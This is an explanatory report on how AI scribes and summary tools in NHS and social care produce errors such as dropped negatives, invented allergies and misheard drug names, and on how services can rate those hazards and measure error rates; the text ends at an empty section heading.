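# Checking AI-written patient and social-care summaries, and what to do when the checks fail

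## How the summaries are made and how they go wrong

AI-written summaries in health and social care are notes, letters and assessments that a language model drafts from the recording of a conversation or from records already on file. A professional must check them before anyone relies on them. Hospitals, GP practices and councils in England use them. One patient in England was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other conditions. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the software that wrote it up had dropped "null". The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported the case from a warning by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, which had collected several similar cases.

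### The products and the people who read them

The software in that case was an AI scribe, which records a consultation or visit and drafts a note from it. The consultation note is the most familiar of four common outputs. The next doctor or nurse to open the record uses this note to decide what to prescribe and follow up. Many scribes also draft the letter to the patient and the referral letter, which a specialist uses to judge how urgent the case is.

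A discharge summary is the letter a hospital sends when a patient leaves, and the GP relies on it to update the medication list and arrange further tests. The tool NHS England is introducing drafts this letter by pulling diagnoses and test results from the patient's medical record, rather than by listening to conversations. After a professional has reviewed the letter, the hospital uses it for discharge and for referral to follow-up care, according to National Health Executive.

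Summaries of long records condense years of entries and letters into something a clinician can read in a minute or two, and staff use them to decide who needs a review or screening appointment. Nolan (2025) reported that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because a summary by Annie, a tool from Anima Health, falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also included an invented hospital address. NHS officials attributed the incident to a one-off human error, which may well explain why the summary was approved, but the software produced the false diagnosis.

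The fourth product is the social-care assessment or case note. Newcastle City Council uses a tool called Magic Notes to write up conversations with residents, their carers and care providers. Its staff use these write-ups to plan care, carry out assessments and decide on follow-up. Social workers and their managers read these documents, and sometimes a court does later.

GPs' use of AI scribes has spread quickly and rather informally. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 598 GPs and found that 40% used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. The GPs named 34 different products. Among current users, 63% said they chose their scribe on a colleague's recommendation and 26% said their practice had commissioned it. About one in eleven of those who described their use went beyond note-taking and used the scribe to help with diagnosis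 or management. An earlier survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, found that only 14% of 1,003 GPs were using scribes in August 2025. The two surveys drew on different samples, so the gap reflects both real growth and differences in who answered.

Chelsea and Westminster hospital trust has used the discharge tool since August 2025, and EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reported that it was live at a second London trust in 2026. Doctors' organisations asked for more evidence of its safety before the planned national rollout, according to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). NHS England's Midlands region picked a single supplier of AI-written clinical notes, according to *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026). In social care, around a third of social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe, according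 to an estimate in *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025). One such tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026).

### From conversation to file

Newcastle has published details of each step in producing a summary with Magic Notes. A social worker visits a resident, gets verbal consent and records the conversation on a council device. The audio goes to the supplier's servers, where a speech-recognition model turns it into a transcript and a language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into a draft summary. The social worker reads both, corrects the draft and pastes it into the council's case-management system. A GP's consultation note is made in much the same way, although some AI scribes write directly into the patient record. Discharge summaries and record summaries start from documents, so they need no recording or transcription.

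The source is whatever the software works from, such as a recording, a transcript or a set of records, and it can be incomplete or wrong before any model runs. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes a review of 27 articles. The review found that patients may hold back about drug use, domestic abuse or their mental health when they know a machine is recording, and that scribes can miss gestures, facial expressions and emotional state. If the source is a set of records, it may contain a mistake made years ago, which a faithful summary will repeat.

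Transcription comes next. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that accuracy may suffer with some accents and regional dialects, speech impairments, speakers of English as a second language, and badly placed microphones. Clinicians have reported scribes confusing "did" with "did not". Drug names are a particular hazard because many sound alike. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, then used AI models to look for errors in the notes and try to refute each finding. In one note, Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Such an error probably starts with the speech recognition, but the audit compared finished notes with transcripts and did not trace each error to the stage that produced it.

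The language model then has to choose what to keep, since a summary leaves out most of a conversation. Scholars whose article Durham University has publicised argue that a scribe is for this reason closer to another clinician in the room than to a stenographer. What the model keeps depends partly on the template. One of the three products in the audit repeatedly omitted the working diagnosis: in one consultation the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded the resulting advice but no diagnosis. Fox and colleagues attribute these errors to that product's note format, because they occurred with both of its templates and in none of the other two products' notes. The Edinburgh review found a more general tendency to favour clinical facts over the patient's own account of the illness.

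Selection overlaps with drafting, in which the model writes the sentences and has to fill in points that the conversation left open. NHS England gives the example of a patient's hypothetical remark being recorded as a confirmed diagnosis. Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded an ECG (a heart tracing) as done in clinic that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. They also found physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls. During one of these calls, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the scribe still produced an examination section describing the rash.

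Scribes can also invent details when part of the audio is inaudible. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe filled in "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone who may be having a heart attack. The test setup explains some of this, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record, where the name would already be filled in. But a patient's answer about allergies can be inaudible in any consultation.

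The person who approves a summary is meant to catch these errors. NHS England tells staff to check notes and letters before adding anything to the record, and holds them responsible for keeping the record correct. Newcastle requires its practitioners to go through the transcript as well. But some of the social workers interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works, spent a few minutes checking, while others spent hours.

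Filing can add errors. A user who copies and pastes by hand can put an accurate note into the wrong person's record, which is one reason NHS England wants scribes connected to the record system. Some scribes also attach clinical codes, the standard labels that computers search to draw up lists of patients, and a wrong code can put someone on a list without anybody rereading the note. Once filed, the note becomes part of the source for the next discharge letter or record summary, but the recording may be deleted. Newcastle's supplier deletes its data within 120 days, so anyone who questions the case note after that has no recording to compare it with.

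### Four classes of error

People who audit these notes usually sort the errors into four classes. Biro, Handley and colleagues used these classes in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025) to assess notes that two commercial AI scribes produced while researchers and junior doctors read out scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. Fox and colleagues used the same classes.

| Class | What it means | Example |
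|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something that matters in the source is missing from the summary | A summary lacked the consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication (The Next Web) |
| Addition | The summary contains something that the source does not support; many people call this a hallucination | A note had the doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed (The Next Web) |
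| Wrong output | The summary covers the right point but gets it wrong | Ibuprofen, which a patient took for period pain, became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug (Fox and colleagues) |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The content is correct but does not belong there | A note dwelt on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit (Biro and colleagues) |

Some errors do not fit neatly into the table's categories. In the demyelination case, the scribe left out a word and so stated the opposite of the truth. This could count as an omission, but Fox and colleagues class reversed negatives as wrong output. They also found an error that fitted none of the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew it and chose a wrist brace, but two of the three products recorded the splint as treatment given. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so the scribes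 had neither invented nor misheard it.

The classes are useful mainly because they need different kinds of attention. A reader who knows the case can sometimes recognise an addition or a wrong output because it is on the page. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest class to catch, because the clinician has to notice what is missing by recalling what was said, perhaps after seeing several more patients. The reported frequency of each class depends heavily on who counts the errors and what standard they use.

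Errors of the same class can differ in seriousness. For example, a summary can omit a trivial detail or an allergy. In this report, a "critical error" is an error of any class that could plausibly change care, safety or a decision about the person.

### Why a wrong note looks right

Verification means checking a summary before anyone relies on it, usually by comparing it with its source. The reviewer is the clinician, social worker or other person who checks and approves the summary. In an automatic check, software does part of this work, often using a second language model that reads the source and the summary and reports problems.

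AI-written notes are hard to check because they read well whether or not they are right. When a doctor types a note in a hurry, the gaps and doubts tend to be visible, as an empty allergy field, a question mark or half a sentence. A language model will write a complete and confident sentence about something it has no information on. Fox and colleagues call such an invented detail a "fluent failure" and expect readers to miss it easily, though they did not test what clinicians notice when they sign notes. The social workers in Parker's research had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts as well as "gibberish" around people's names, so people do sometimes catch fluent errors. But a well-formed false sentence is harder to spot than gibberish, because it looks wrong only to someone who remembers the conversation or goes back to the recording.

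The Next Web draws a narrower lesson from the Healthwatch cases: nobody was misled by an invented fact, and the scribes recorded real sentences slightly wrong. This fits "null demyelination" and the confusion of two similar drug names, but not the Prozac entry, which did not come from a real sentence. A reviewer who looks only for garbled words would miss an entry like that.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes matters worse. NHS England lists it among the risks that organisations using scribes need to reduce. Even a careful reviewer who has approved fifty good notes in a row has reason to expect the next one to be good, and will probably read it faster. Using a scribe may also weaken the memory that the reviewer relies on to check the note. The Edinburgh review cites clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, or did not remember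 the patient at the next appointment.

Services therefore also need to prepare a fallback for when a summary fails a check, the tool is unavailable or its use has to stop. Newcastle already has one for residents who object to being recorded. The social worker stops the recording, deletes it and takes notes with pen and paper, and the resident's access to care stays the same.

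## Rating the harm a wrong summary could do

The harm a wrong summary does depends on what someone does after reading it. One scribe wrote cetirizine, an antihistamine, instead of Cetraben, a moisturiser, and another recorded an aspirin allergy the patient didn't have. A patient given the antihistamine tablet will probably come back with dry skin, but a patient who goes without aspirin during a heart attack is more likely to die. Nobody has time to check every statement as carefully as the aspirin entry deserves, so services need to decide in advance which errors matter most. They do this in a hazard log, a running list of the ways a system could cause harm. Each entry has a rating and a control, which is anything the organisation does to make the harm less likely.

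### Four questions for each line

A useful entry names one error and states who would act on it, what they would do, how bad the result would be for the patient, whether anyone could reverse it, and who could notice the error in time. Nobody can rate an entry as vague as "the summary may contain inaccuracies".

If a summary drops the "null" from "null demyelination", a GP could read that a test found nerve damage, tell the patient and refer them to a neurologist. The patient may spend weeks believing they have multiple sclerosis. The neurologist will find the mistake on opening the original result, so lasting physical harm is unlikely. But the patient could not have noticed the mistake, and a wrong diagnostic code may stay on the record. The last question needs the most care. "The clinician will check" is a poor answer unless the clinician will see something that reveals the error.

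The first rating should assume that nobody checks the summary. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used the same rule for a system that reviewed patients' medicines. A clinician rated 178 failures, found in 148 patients, by the likely outcome if someone carried out the system's recommendation without further review, on a scale from no harm to death. The rule suits summaries too, because without it a team can give an error a low rating on the assumption that the reviewer will catch it, and then use that rating to justify a lighter review.

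A second rating, made with the controls in place, shows what the controls achieve. NHS England's hazard log template has columns headed "Initial clinical risk" and "Existing controls", and people fill them in inconsistently, according to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*. Safehand, a consultancy, runs more than 25 courses a year on the subject and reports that the question of how to fill in the columns comes up every time. A team can avoid this confusion by writing at the top of the log which checks each rating takes into account.

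Besides wrong text, NHS England lists delayed outputs as a clinical hazard, and system failures and lost data as technical risks. A correct discharge letter that arrives after the patient has run out of tablets can do as much harm as one that leaves the tablets out.

A hospital or practice can start from hazard logs that others have written. The Professional Record Standards Body, which sets out what clinical documents should contain, publishes one with its *eDischarge Summary Standard*. That log covers the hazards of implementing the standard, so a hospital would have to add those of using a language model. In South West England, an NHS programme gives GP practices a log of known hazards for scribes, and practices that run pilots report their findings to the programme. NHS England has promised example logs for scribes during 2026 and 2027.

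### What the English standards require

Two national standards make the hazard log a formal duty. DCB0129 applies to the supplier of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both date from 2009, and the current versions are from 2018. The supplier has to identify the hazards in its product and write a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the product is safe enough to use. The hospital, practice or council then does the same for its own setting.

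The supplier and the hospital both need to assess the harm because they know different things. The supplier knows how its software fails, but only the hospital knows who opens the letter, how rushed they are and which other records they can see. The supplier's side can also hand over hazards that it cannot control. The *Transfers of care clinical safety case*, written for discharge summaries, has a separate section for hazards "transferred to implementation". A hospital that files the supplier's safety case without reading it could leave those hazards uncontrolled.

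Each organisation needs a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, such as a nurse, doctor or social worker. The officer reviews the hazards, makes sure someone has dealt with them before the system goes live, and gives the clinical sign-off, according to NHS England. The officer's professional background matters most for the severity ratings, because a software engineer can see that a summary has changed "weekly" to "daily" but may not know for which drugs that error could be fatal.

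The practice's partners remain accountable for the risk even after the officer signs, according to *System-level and pilot approach to clinical risk management for primary care*, guidance that the South West programme has adopted. A practice may use lessons from another practice's pilot, but it has to record that it did so and why, and it cannot claim that the other practice did the safety work on its behalf.

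Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than having to comply with them, although NHS England calls them "mandatory". Parliament has since created stronger powers. A duty to comply with information standards came into force in July 2025, and since February 2026 it can extend to IT suppliers. In its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS England says it expects future revisions to use these powers, but the 2018 versions do not. The review's 11 focus groups named AI governance as one of the critical gaps and thought the current ways of securing compliance were insufficient. The consultation closed in September 2026.

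The standards have become more important for basic scribes. NHS England's earlier guidance held that a product which summarises would probably count as a medical device. In July 2026 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, decided that some products do not count if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, as NHS England told hospital boards in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply whether or not a product is a medical device. For a scribe outside device regulation, the hazard log may be the main written assessment of what its errors could do to patients, though the log may not exist. Most of the scribe users surveyed by Derksen and colleagues had chosen their product on a colleague's advice, and they may never have seen a log.

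### The severity and likelihood scales

The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers the information in shared care records, rates harm on five levels. For a single patient, "minor" harm means an injury that heals quickly, or upset and inconvenience. "Significant" harm means a minor injury that will not heal quickly, or significant psychological trauma. "Considerable" harm means a severe injury with recovery expected in the short term, or severe psychological trauma. "Major" harm means death or permanent, life-changing incapacity. The same harm to several patients is rated one level higher, so "catastrophic" means several deaths or several people with permanent, life-changing incapacity.

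The likelihood scale also has five levels, from "very low" (a negligible or nearly negligible possibility) to "very high" (certain or almost certain). A grid turns each pair of ratings into a risk score:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
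| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Risks scored 4 or 5 are unacceptable, and the organisation must reduce them. A risk scored 3 is undesirable, and the organisation may accept it only when further reduction is impractical. The organisation may tolerate a 2 if the cost of reducing the risk would outweigh the benefit, and a 1 needs no action.

The likelihood words do not specify what the likelihood refers to, such as one letter or a year's letters, and the choice can change the rating. Suppose that wrong doses in discharge letters permanently disable one patient for every 20,000 letters, and that a hospital sends 60,000 letters a year. The likelihood per letter is very low, so the grid gives a 2, which is tolerable. Over a year, the hospital should expect about three patients to be disabled, so the grid gives a 5. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows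 likelihood bands based on expected events, such as once per year on one site. Such bands would suit summary tools well, because even a tiny rate of harm per letter can mean regular harm at a busy hospital.

The severity scale is also rather narrow. It measures injury and psychological trauma, but has no level for the loss of a care package or a false statement in a social-care file.

### Adding detectability: the Geneva framework

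The grid leaves out the fourth question, who could notice in time. Engineers have long included it in failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). A team lists the ways a process can fail (the failure modes) and scores each for occurrence, severity and detectability. A high detectability score usually means the failure is hard to detect.

Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to AI-written clinical summaries in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, and describe their framework as the first of its kind. Eight experts from several disciplines drew up a list of failure modes from the literature and their own discussions. The final framework has 14 failure modes, grouped into categories, and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. The researchers then used GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model, to write 36 discharge summaries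 from real records at the Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers marked up the summaries independently in two rounds.

Agreement among reviewers improved between the rounds. By the end, it was moderate to substantial on which failure modes a summary contained, and good on how severe and how detectable they were. This is encouraging, because a hazard log is of little use if its ratings depend on who does the rating. Reviewers may have agreed less on which failures were present than on their severity and detectability, but "moderate" and "good" come from different measures and may not be comparable. The reviewers also found the framework easy to use, giving it 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted usability questionnaire.

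But the 36 summaries came from only four patients. Such a small set may include no transplant patients, children or people taking drugs with a narrow margin of safety, and the reviewers may have agreed better partly because they came to know the cases. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, because they can share the same mistaken idea of how a GP reads a letter. *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, which applied the method to a mass Covid vaccination campaign, acknowledges that choosing and scoring failure modes is unavoidably subjective. That team wrote down explicit criteria for every score, and all its members discussed every failure. A hospital could do the same with few extra resources.

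### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Teams that use FMECA usually multiply the scores for severity, occurrence and detectability into a single risk priority number and work down the list from the highest. Suppose a team scores two errors on five-point scales. The first can kill but is rare and fairly easy to notice, so it scores 5, 1 and 2, which gives a risk priority number of 10. The second does minor harm, happens now and then and is equally easy to notice, so it scores 2, 3 and 2, which gives 12.

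- Fatal error: 5 × 1 × 2 = 10
- Minor error: 2 × 3 × 2 = 12

The minor error comes out on top, and a team with time for only one control would leave the fatal error alone.

Multiplying the scores is based on expected harm, which is an error's probability times the damage it does. By that measure, a sufficiently rare disaster can matter less than a daily nuisance. But the calculation requires real quantities, and the scores are only ranks, so a severity of 5 does not mean two and a half times the harm of a severity of 2. If each step on each scale stood for a tenfold increase, which is closer to how people think about death and inconvenience, it would be correct to add the scores instead. The fatal error would then score 8 and the minor one 7, making the fatal error ten times as important. The ranking depends on an assumption about the scales that the people filling in the form have probably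 never discussed.

Car manufacturers used to rank faults by a risk priority number, the product of ten-point scores for severity, occurrence and detection, which could rank a deadly fault no higher than a trivial one. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020) compares a fault that can kill the customer, scored 10, 8 and 3, with one that causes at worst a minor annoyance, scored 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240. To compensate, manufacturers added a rule that any fault with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its product. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *White Paper FMEA* (2023) confirms. Their joint handbook, which AIAG (2019) announced, has teams consider the three scores both separately and together. Teams look up the priority in a table that gives most weight to severity,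 then to occurrence and then to detection.

Parts of the NHS still multiply severity by likelihood, which can rank a minor event above a catastrophic one. In *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from the NHS trust RDaSH, a catastrophic but rare event scores 5 × 1 = 5, a moderate risk, while a minor but likely event scores 2 × 4 = 8, a high risk. The grid in the Core Information Standard doesn't simply multiply the two, but it has a milder form of the same fault. A single death of very low likelihood gets a 2, and a near-certain minor upset gets a 3.

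Teams tend to give an error a low detectability score when they expect the reviewer to notice it. This lowers the product of the scores and can move the error down the list. That expectation is unsafe because automation bias can lead reviewers to trust the summary and miss the error.

A better procedure keeps the scores for severity, likelihood and detectability separate and starts with severity. Any error that could plausibly cause death or permanent harm gets its own control, however rare or easy to notice the team thinks it is. The team then ranks errors of similar severity by likelihood and detectability. Frequent minor errors still deserve attention, partly because they use up the reviewer's time and patience, but they should not take priority over a fatal one. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue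 for a similar separation whenever an institution uses an AI system's claim about a person, between how well the evidence supports the claim and the consequences of relying on it.

Putting severity first can inflate the ratings, because almost any clinical error could conceivably lead to death, and a log that rates every line "major" helps nobody. The best way to prevent this is to have the team write out the chain of events from the error to the harm. If the chain needs four unlucky steps in a row, the rating should come down. Two people should also rate each line separately before they compare, since the first rating spoken in a meeting tends to stick.

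### How an average hides the rare severe error

Averaging harm scores over many errors can be even more misleading, as an early study of emergency-department summaries shows. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summarise the notes of 100 patients discharged from a San Francisco hospital. Newer models have long overtaken the June 2023 versions they used, so the error rates are out of date, but the pattern in the harm scores is still relevant.

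Reviewers found no error in 33 of the 100 GPT-4 summaries. An emergency physician scored every error in the other 67 for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean score was 0.57, between no harm and inconvenience. The researchers correctly concluded that the average potential for harm per error was low.

Three errors scored 4 or more, which on this scale means at least the potential for permanent harm. The worst, which scored 6, was a summary that recorded "vertigo, likely due to a stroke" for a patient whose actual diagnosis was migraine. The other two scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated a "code stroke", the emergency call for suspected stroke, and the other left out the patient's measured eye pressure, which can be a sign of a condition that destroys sight.

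The study's error counts add up to 122, so these three made up about 2.5% of the total. Without them the mean would have been about 0.47. The means for a tool that made no severe errors and a tool that made three in 100 summaries would have differed by only a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, which a buyer would hardly have noticed. The buyer would have learned far more from a count of errors at each severity level and a description of every severe one.

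The severe cases are imperfect evidence. A single physician scored the harm, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. The false stroke arose because the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes, and the model filled one of the gaps with a diagnosis. A hospital's own notes would not have such gaps, but recordings have inaudible passages, and the invented aspirin allergy arose in much the same way.

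### A log of five lines for a discharge summary

The log below applies the four questions to errors a discharge summary could contain. Each rating is for the worst plausible result if nobody checks the summary before it goes out, using the NHS severity levels for a single patient. The cases and ratings are illustrative, and a Clinical Safety Officer would have to set them for a particular ward.

| Error in the summary | Who acts, and how | Worst plausible result | Who could notice in time | Severity |
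|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allergy:** a penicillin allergy is missing | An out-of-hours doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a penicillin | A fatal allergic reaction, perhaps within minutes | The patient, if well enough to say so; a pharmacist who can see an older record | Major |
| **Dose:** weekly methotrexate, for arthritis, becomes daily | The GP changes the repeat prescription | Bone-marrow failure and death, unless someone stops the drug early | The pharmacist; a patient who knows the usual routine | Major |
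| **Pending test:** the letter omits a biopsy result that is still to come | Nobody acts, because the GP does not know to look for it | A cancer goes untreated for months, perhaps until it is too late | The hospital team, when the result arrives; the patient, if told to expect it | Major |
| **Diagnosis:** migraine becomes stroke | The GP records a stroke and starts a drug to prevent clots | Serious but treatable bleeding; the false diagnosis spreads to later letters | The patient; a GP who sees that the rest of the letter does not fit | Considerable |
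| **Follow-up date:** a routine blood-pressure check in two weeks becomes two months | The practice books the later date | A few weeks of poorly controlled blood pressure, easily put right | The patient; the practice nurse | Minor |

Three lines share the top severity, so their order depends on the other questions. The pending test should probably come first, because a letter that omits a biopsy looks complete, whereas a GP may query an odd dose. The allergy comes next, because once the patient has swallowed the tablet there may be no time to correct the mistake. The wrong dose comes last, because a pharmacist usually sees it and it takes longer to cause harm. All three still need a control, and the ratings later help decide how much checking each part of a letter gets.

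The diagnosis line shows how much ratings can differ. Its rating of "considerable" depends on the patient recovering from the bleed, but the physician in the GPT-4 study rated a very similar error 6 out of 7, for severe permanent harm. When raters disagree like this, the higher rating should stand until they agree on which chain of events they are rating.

The table has no column for likelihood, because likelihood has to be measured and guesses are worth little here. Ranking errors by frequency would be a mistake in any case. In the GPT-4 summaries, Williams and colleagues counted 17 invented or wrong follow-up arrangements and only two missing allergies. A team that sorted its log by frequency would have dealt with the follow-up arrangements before the allergies.

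The follow-up line is rated "minor" only because the appointment is routine. A letter with the wrong date for a repeat scan of a suspicious lung shadow could do harm much closer to that of the missing biopsy. The log should therefore have separate lines for routine and urgent follow-up, even though the software makes the same mistake in both.

No team will foresee every hazard before the tool goes live. The withdrawn thumb splint, for example, fitted none of the published error categories. The South West programme gives practices a template for hazards found during a pilot. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested failure analyses by two UK hospital teams, using further methods that a service could apply to its own log. They compared the teams' account of the process with what observers saw, showed the findings to other health professionals,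 and checked them against the hospital trust's incident reports. If an incident has no matching line in the log, it needs a new one, and the lines around it probably need reviewing too.

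## Measuring how often the tool is wrong

A hazard log must record how likely each error is, and the only sound way to estimate this is to compare a sample of summaries with their sources and count the errors. A service should do this before it starts using a tool and keep doing it afterwards, because suppliers change their software and staff see patients unlike anyone in the first test. Published error rates cannot replace a local count. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models and tasks, and some from differences in how researchers count.

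### An audit of three scribes

Fox and colleagues are unusually open about how they counted errors in their August 2026 audit. Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of UK clinicians with actors playing the patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One of the three scribes produced two notes per consultation, in different formats, which brought the total number of notes to 565.

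Language models did nearly all the counting. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times. In each of the first 11 readings it looked for one particular kind of error, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a rival company's model, then each tried to refute each of these against the full transcript, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings, which come to roughly 265 distinct errors because several readings often found the same one.

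The surviving errors affected 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fits the sample reasonably well, is 27.0% to 35.6%. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to a patient record might have prevented, lowers the rate to 24.8%. A scribe connected to the record system might come closer to that rate, but it could also make new errors, for example when the record and the conversation disagree.

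The five largest clusters of errors were these:

| Error | Findings | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines wrong or missing | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Diagnosis missing although the clinician stated it | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| Vague timing turned into an exact date | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Examination recorded for a telephone consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 |

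In one of the medication errors, a clinician told a patient to take up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In a smaller group of errors, notes recorded plans as already done. The number of affected consultations is a better guide to how often the tool is wrong than the number of findings, because one bad consultation can produce many findings. All 18 findings about relatives' illnesses came from a single consultation, in which a scribe recorded the grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's.

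The models graded 476 of the findings as critical, about three-quarters of the total. The earlier stages had already discarded most of the trivial errors, so this proportion doesn't apply to scribe errors as a whole.

The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Ranking them on these figures would be unfair because the product with the lowest rate worked from written transcripts, while the other two worked from audio.

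Clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 findings. A doctor among the authors upheld 20 out of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The samples also included 13 errors that the models had rated important but rejected. The clinicians, who did not know which errors had been rejected, called all 13 genuine and graded 11 of them critical. In total, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown. The samples contained no deliberately false errors, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

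The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and so benefits if buyers believe that errors are common and hard to count. But they did not audit any of their own products, and they published their prompts, findings and code so that anyone can repeat the count.

### The same notes under a different instruction

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on their method. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The strict instruction, used in the main audit, was to reject a possible error if the model could defensibly do so, for instance because the point was trivial, a normal way of writing notes or a reasonable clinical inference. The lenient instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before filing, even if it was minor or arguable.

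| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Checks of the same scribes on the same consultations found errors in from about a quarter to nearly all of the notes, depending on the checking method. Switching to the other company's model doubled the share of notes in which errors were found, even with the same instruction. Using two models and a tiebreak made almost no difference.

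Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what matters. The model confirmed 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading when given the strict instruction, and 88.5% when given the lenient one. No outside standard exists for deciding which instruction is right. Clinicians graded 11 of the rejected errors critical, which suggests that the strict instruction misses things a service would care about, so 31.3% is probably an underestimate.

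An error rate therefore means little without the method used to count the errors. Fox and colleagues point out that NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions but sets no standard for producing it, so a supplier can meet the requirement with almost any number. The audit cites one supplier whose researchers cut the rate of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. That may well be the better definition, but a buyer who compared the 9.1% with a rival's 35% would learn nothing about the products. The buyer needs to see the instructions the reviewers followed and the list of what they excluded.

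### Errors per sentence and errors per note

The best-known low hallucination rate, 1.47% of sentences, comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Doctors compared 12,999 sentences in 450 notes with the consultation transcripts and found hallucinations in 191. The definition covers additions and statements that contradict the transcript. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the study started from the company's own prompts.

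A rate of 1.47% looks about twenty times better than 31.3%, but it is a share of sentences, and a reader relies on whole notes. If a note has 30 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination in the note is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

So about 36% of notes would contain a faulty sentence if errors were independent. In practice errors tend to cluster, because a bad recording spoils several sentences at once, and this lowers the share of notes affected. The share can't exceed 42%, because the study found 191 faulty sentences across 450 notes. The 36% estimate is close to the three-scribe audit's figure, but the two teams used different rules, and this study's 1.47% excludes omissions.

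Asgari and colleagues used a different denominator for omissions, the number of sentences in the transcripts. They reported that the notes left out 3.45% of these sentences, and there were nearly four times as many of them as note sentences, which works out at 3.8 omissions per note. They stress that hallucinations were more often "major" (44%, against 17% of omissions), meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. But there were so many more omissions that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A service that looked only at the percentages could easily put its effort into the wrong type of error.

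The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, one of which used notes written by clinicians, so it does not describe any product either. One failed method, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The model was also old, a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Writing the rules and choosing the raters

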